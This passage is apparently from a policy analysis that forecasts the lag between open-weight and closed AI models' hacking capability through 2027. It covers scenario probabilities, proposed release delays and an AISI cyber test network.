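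Developers may also stop publishing their best weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, or try to remove hacking skill from the models they release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, with little effect. But developers are unlikely to all stop publishing weights at once. Mozilla reported in September that a major American developer had returned to open weights and that the US government had considered a ban and decided against it.

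### Scenarios to the end of 2027

The lag at the end of 2027 will probably be about 2 to 10 months, with perhaps 80% confidence. This range starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 4.9 to 6.9 months. The lag would fall by 2.9 months if it shrank for the next 14 months as fast as AISI's estimates did. It would grow by 3 months if closed models' horizons doubled every 4.7 months and open-weight models' every 6. The confidence level and the probabilities below are judgements based on little more than a year of measurements.

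| Scenario | Lag at the end of 2027 | Conditions | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 4 to 7 months | Both sides improve at similar rates, and at least one leading open-weight developer keeps publishing | 50% |
| Shrinking | Under 4 months | Closed developers delay releases or face binding speed limits, while open-weight developers do not | 20% |
| Growing | Over 7 months | AI speeds up research mainly at closed developers, another jump like Mythos Preview occurs, or leading Chinese developers run short of money or withhold weights | 30% |

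The lag will most likely stay steady, because it did so through the largest jump in closed models so far. Open-weight models would still get better at hacking. If the lag holds and horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the best open-weight model at the end of 2027 will handle tasks about eight times as long as the best one in November 2026 could. It will match closed models released between June and August 2027.

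The lag could shrink if American law slowed only American developers. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Unless China adopted something similar, the lag could shrink by much of that time. Moonshot's policy is to stay at least three months behind public closed models in hacking. If other developers followed a similar policy, that would limit how much the lag shrinks.

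The lag is somewhat more likely to grow than shrink because closed developers have more chips and can use their own models for research before anyone else. The filters on closed models also keep their most advanced exploit work out of distillation data, as The Decoder points out. If closed models' time horizons started doubling every 3.5 months while those of open-weight models still took 4.7 months, the lag would grow by about three months a year. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models, the lag could grow by a month every month for a while.

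AISI's Zero Energy network will be an early test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot. There is about an even chance that an open-weight model will complete it between January and April 2027, which would be a lag of 4 to 7 months. The chance that one does so by the end of 2027 is about 90%, because that allows for a lag of up to 15 months.
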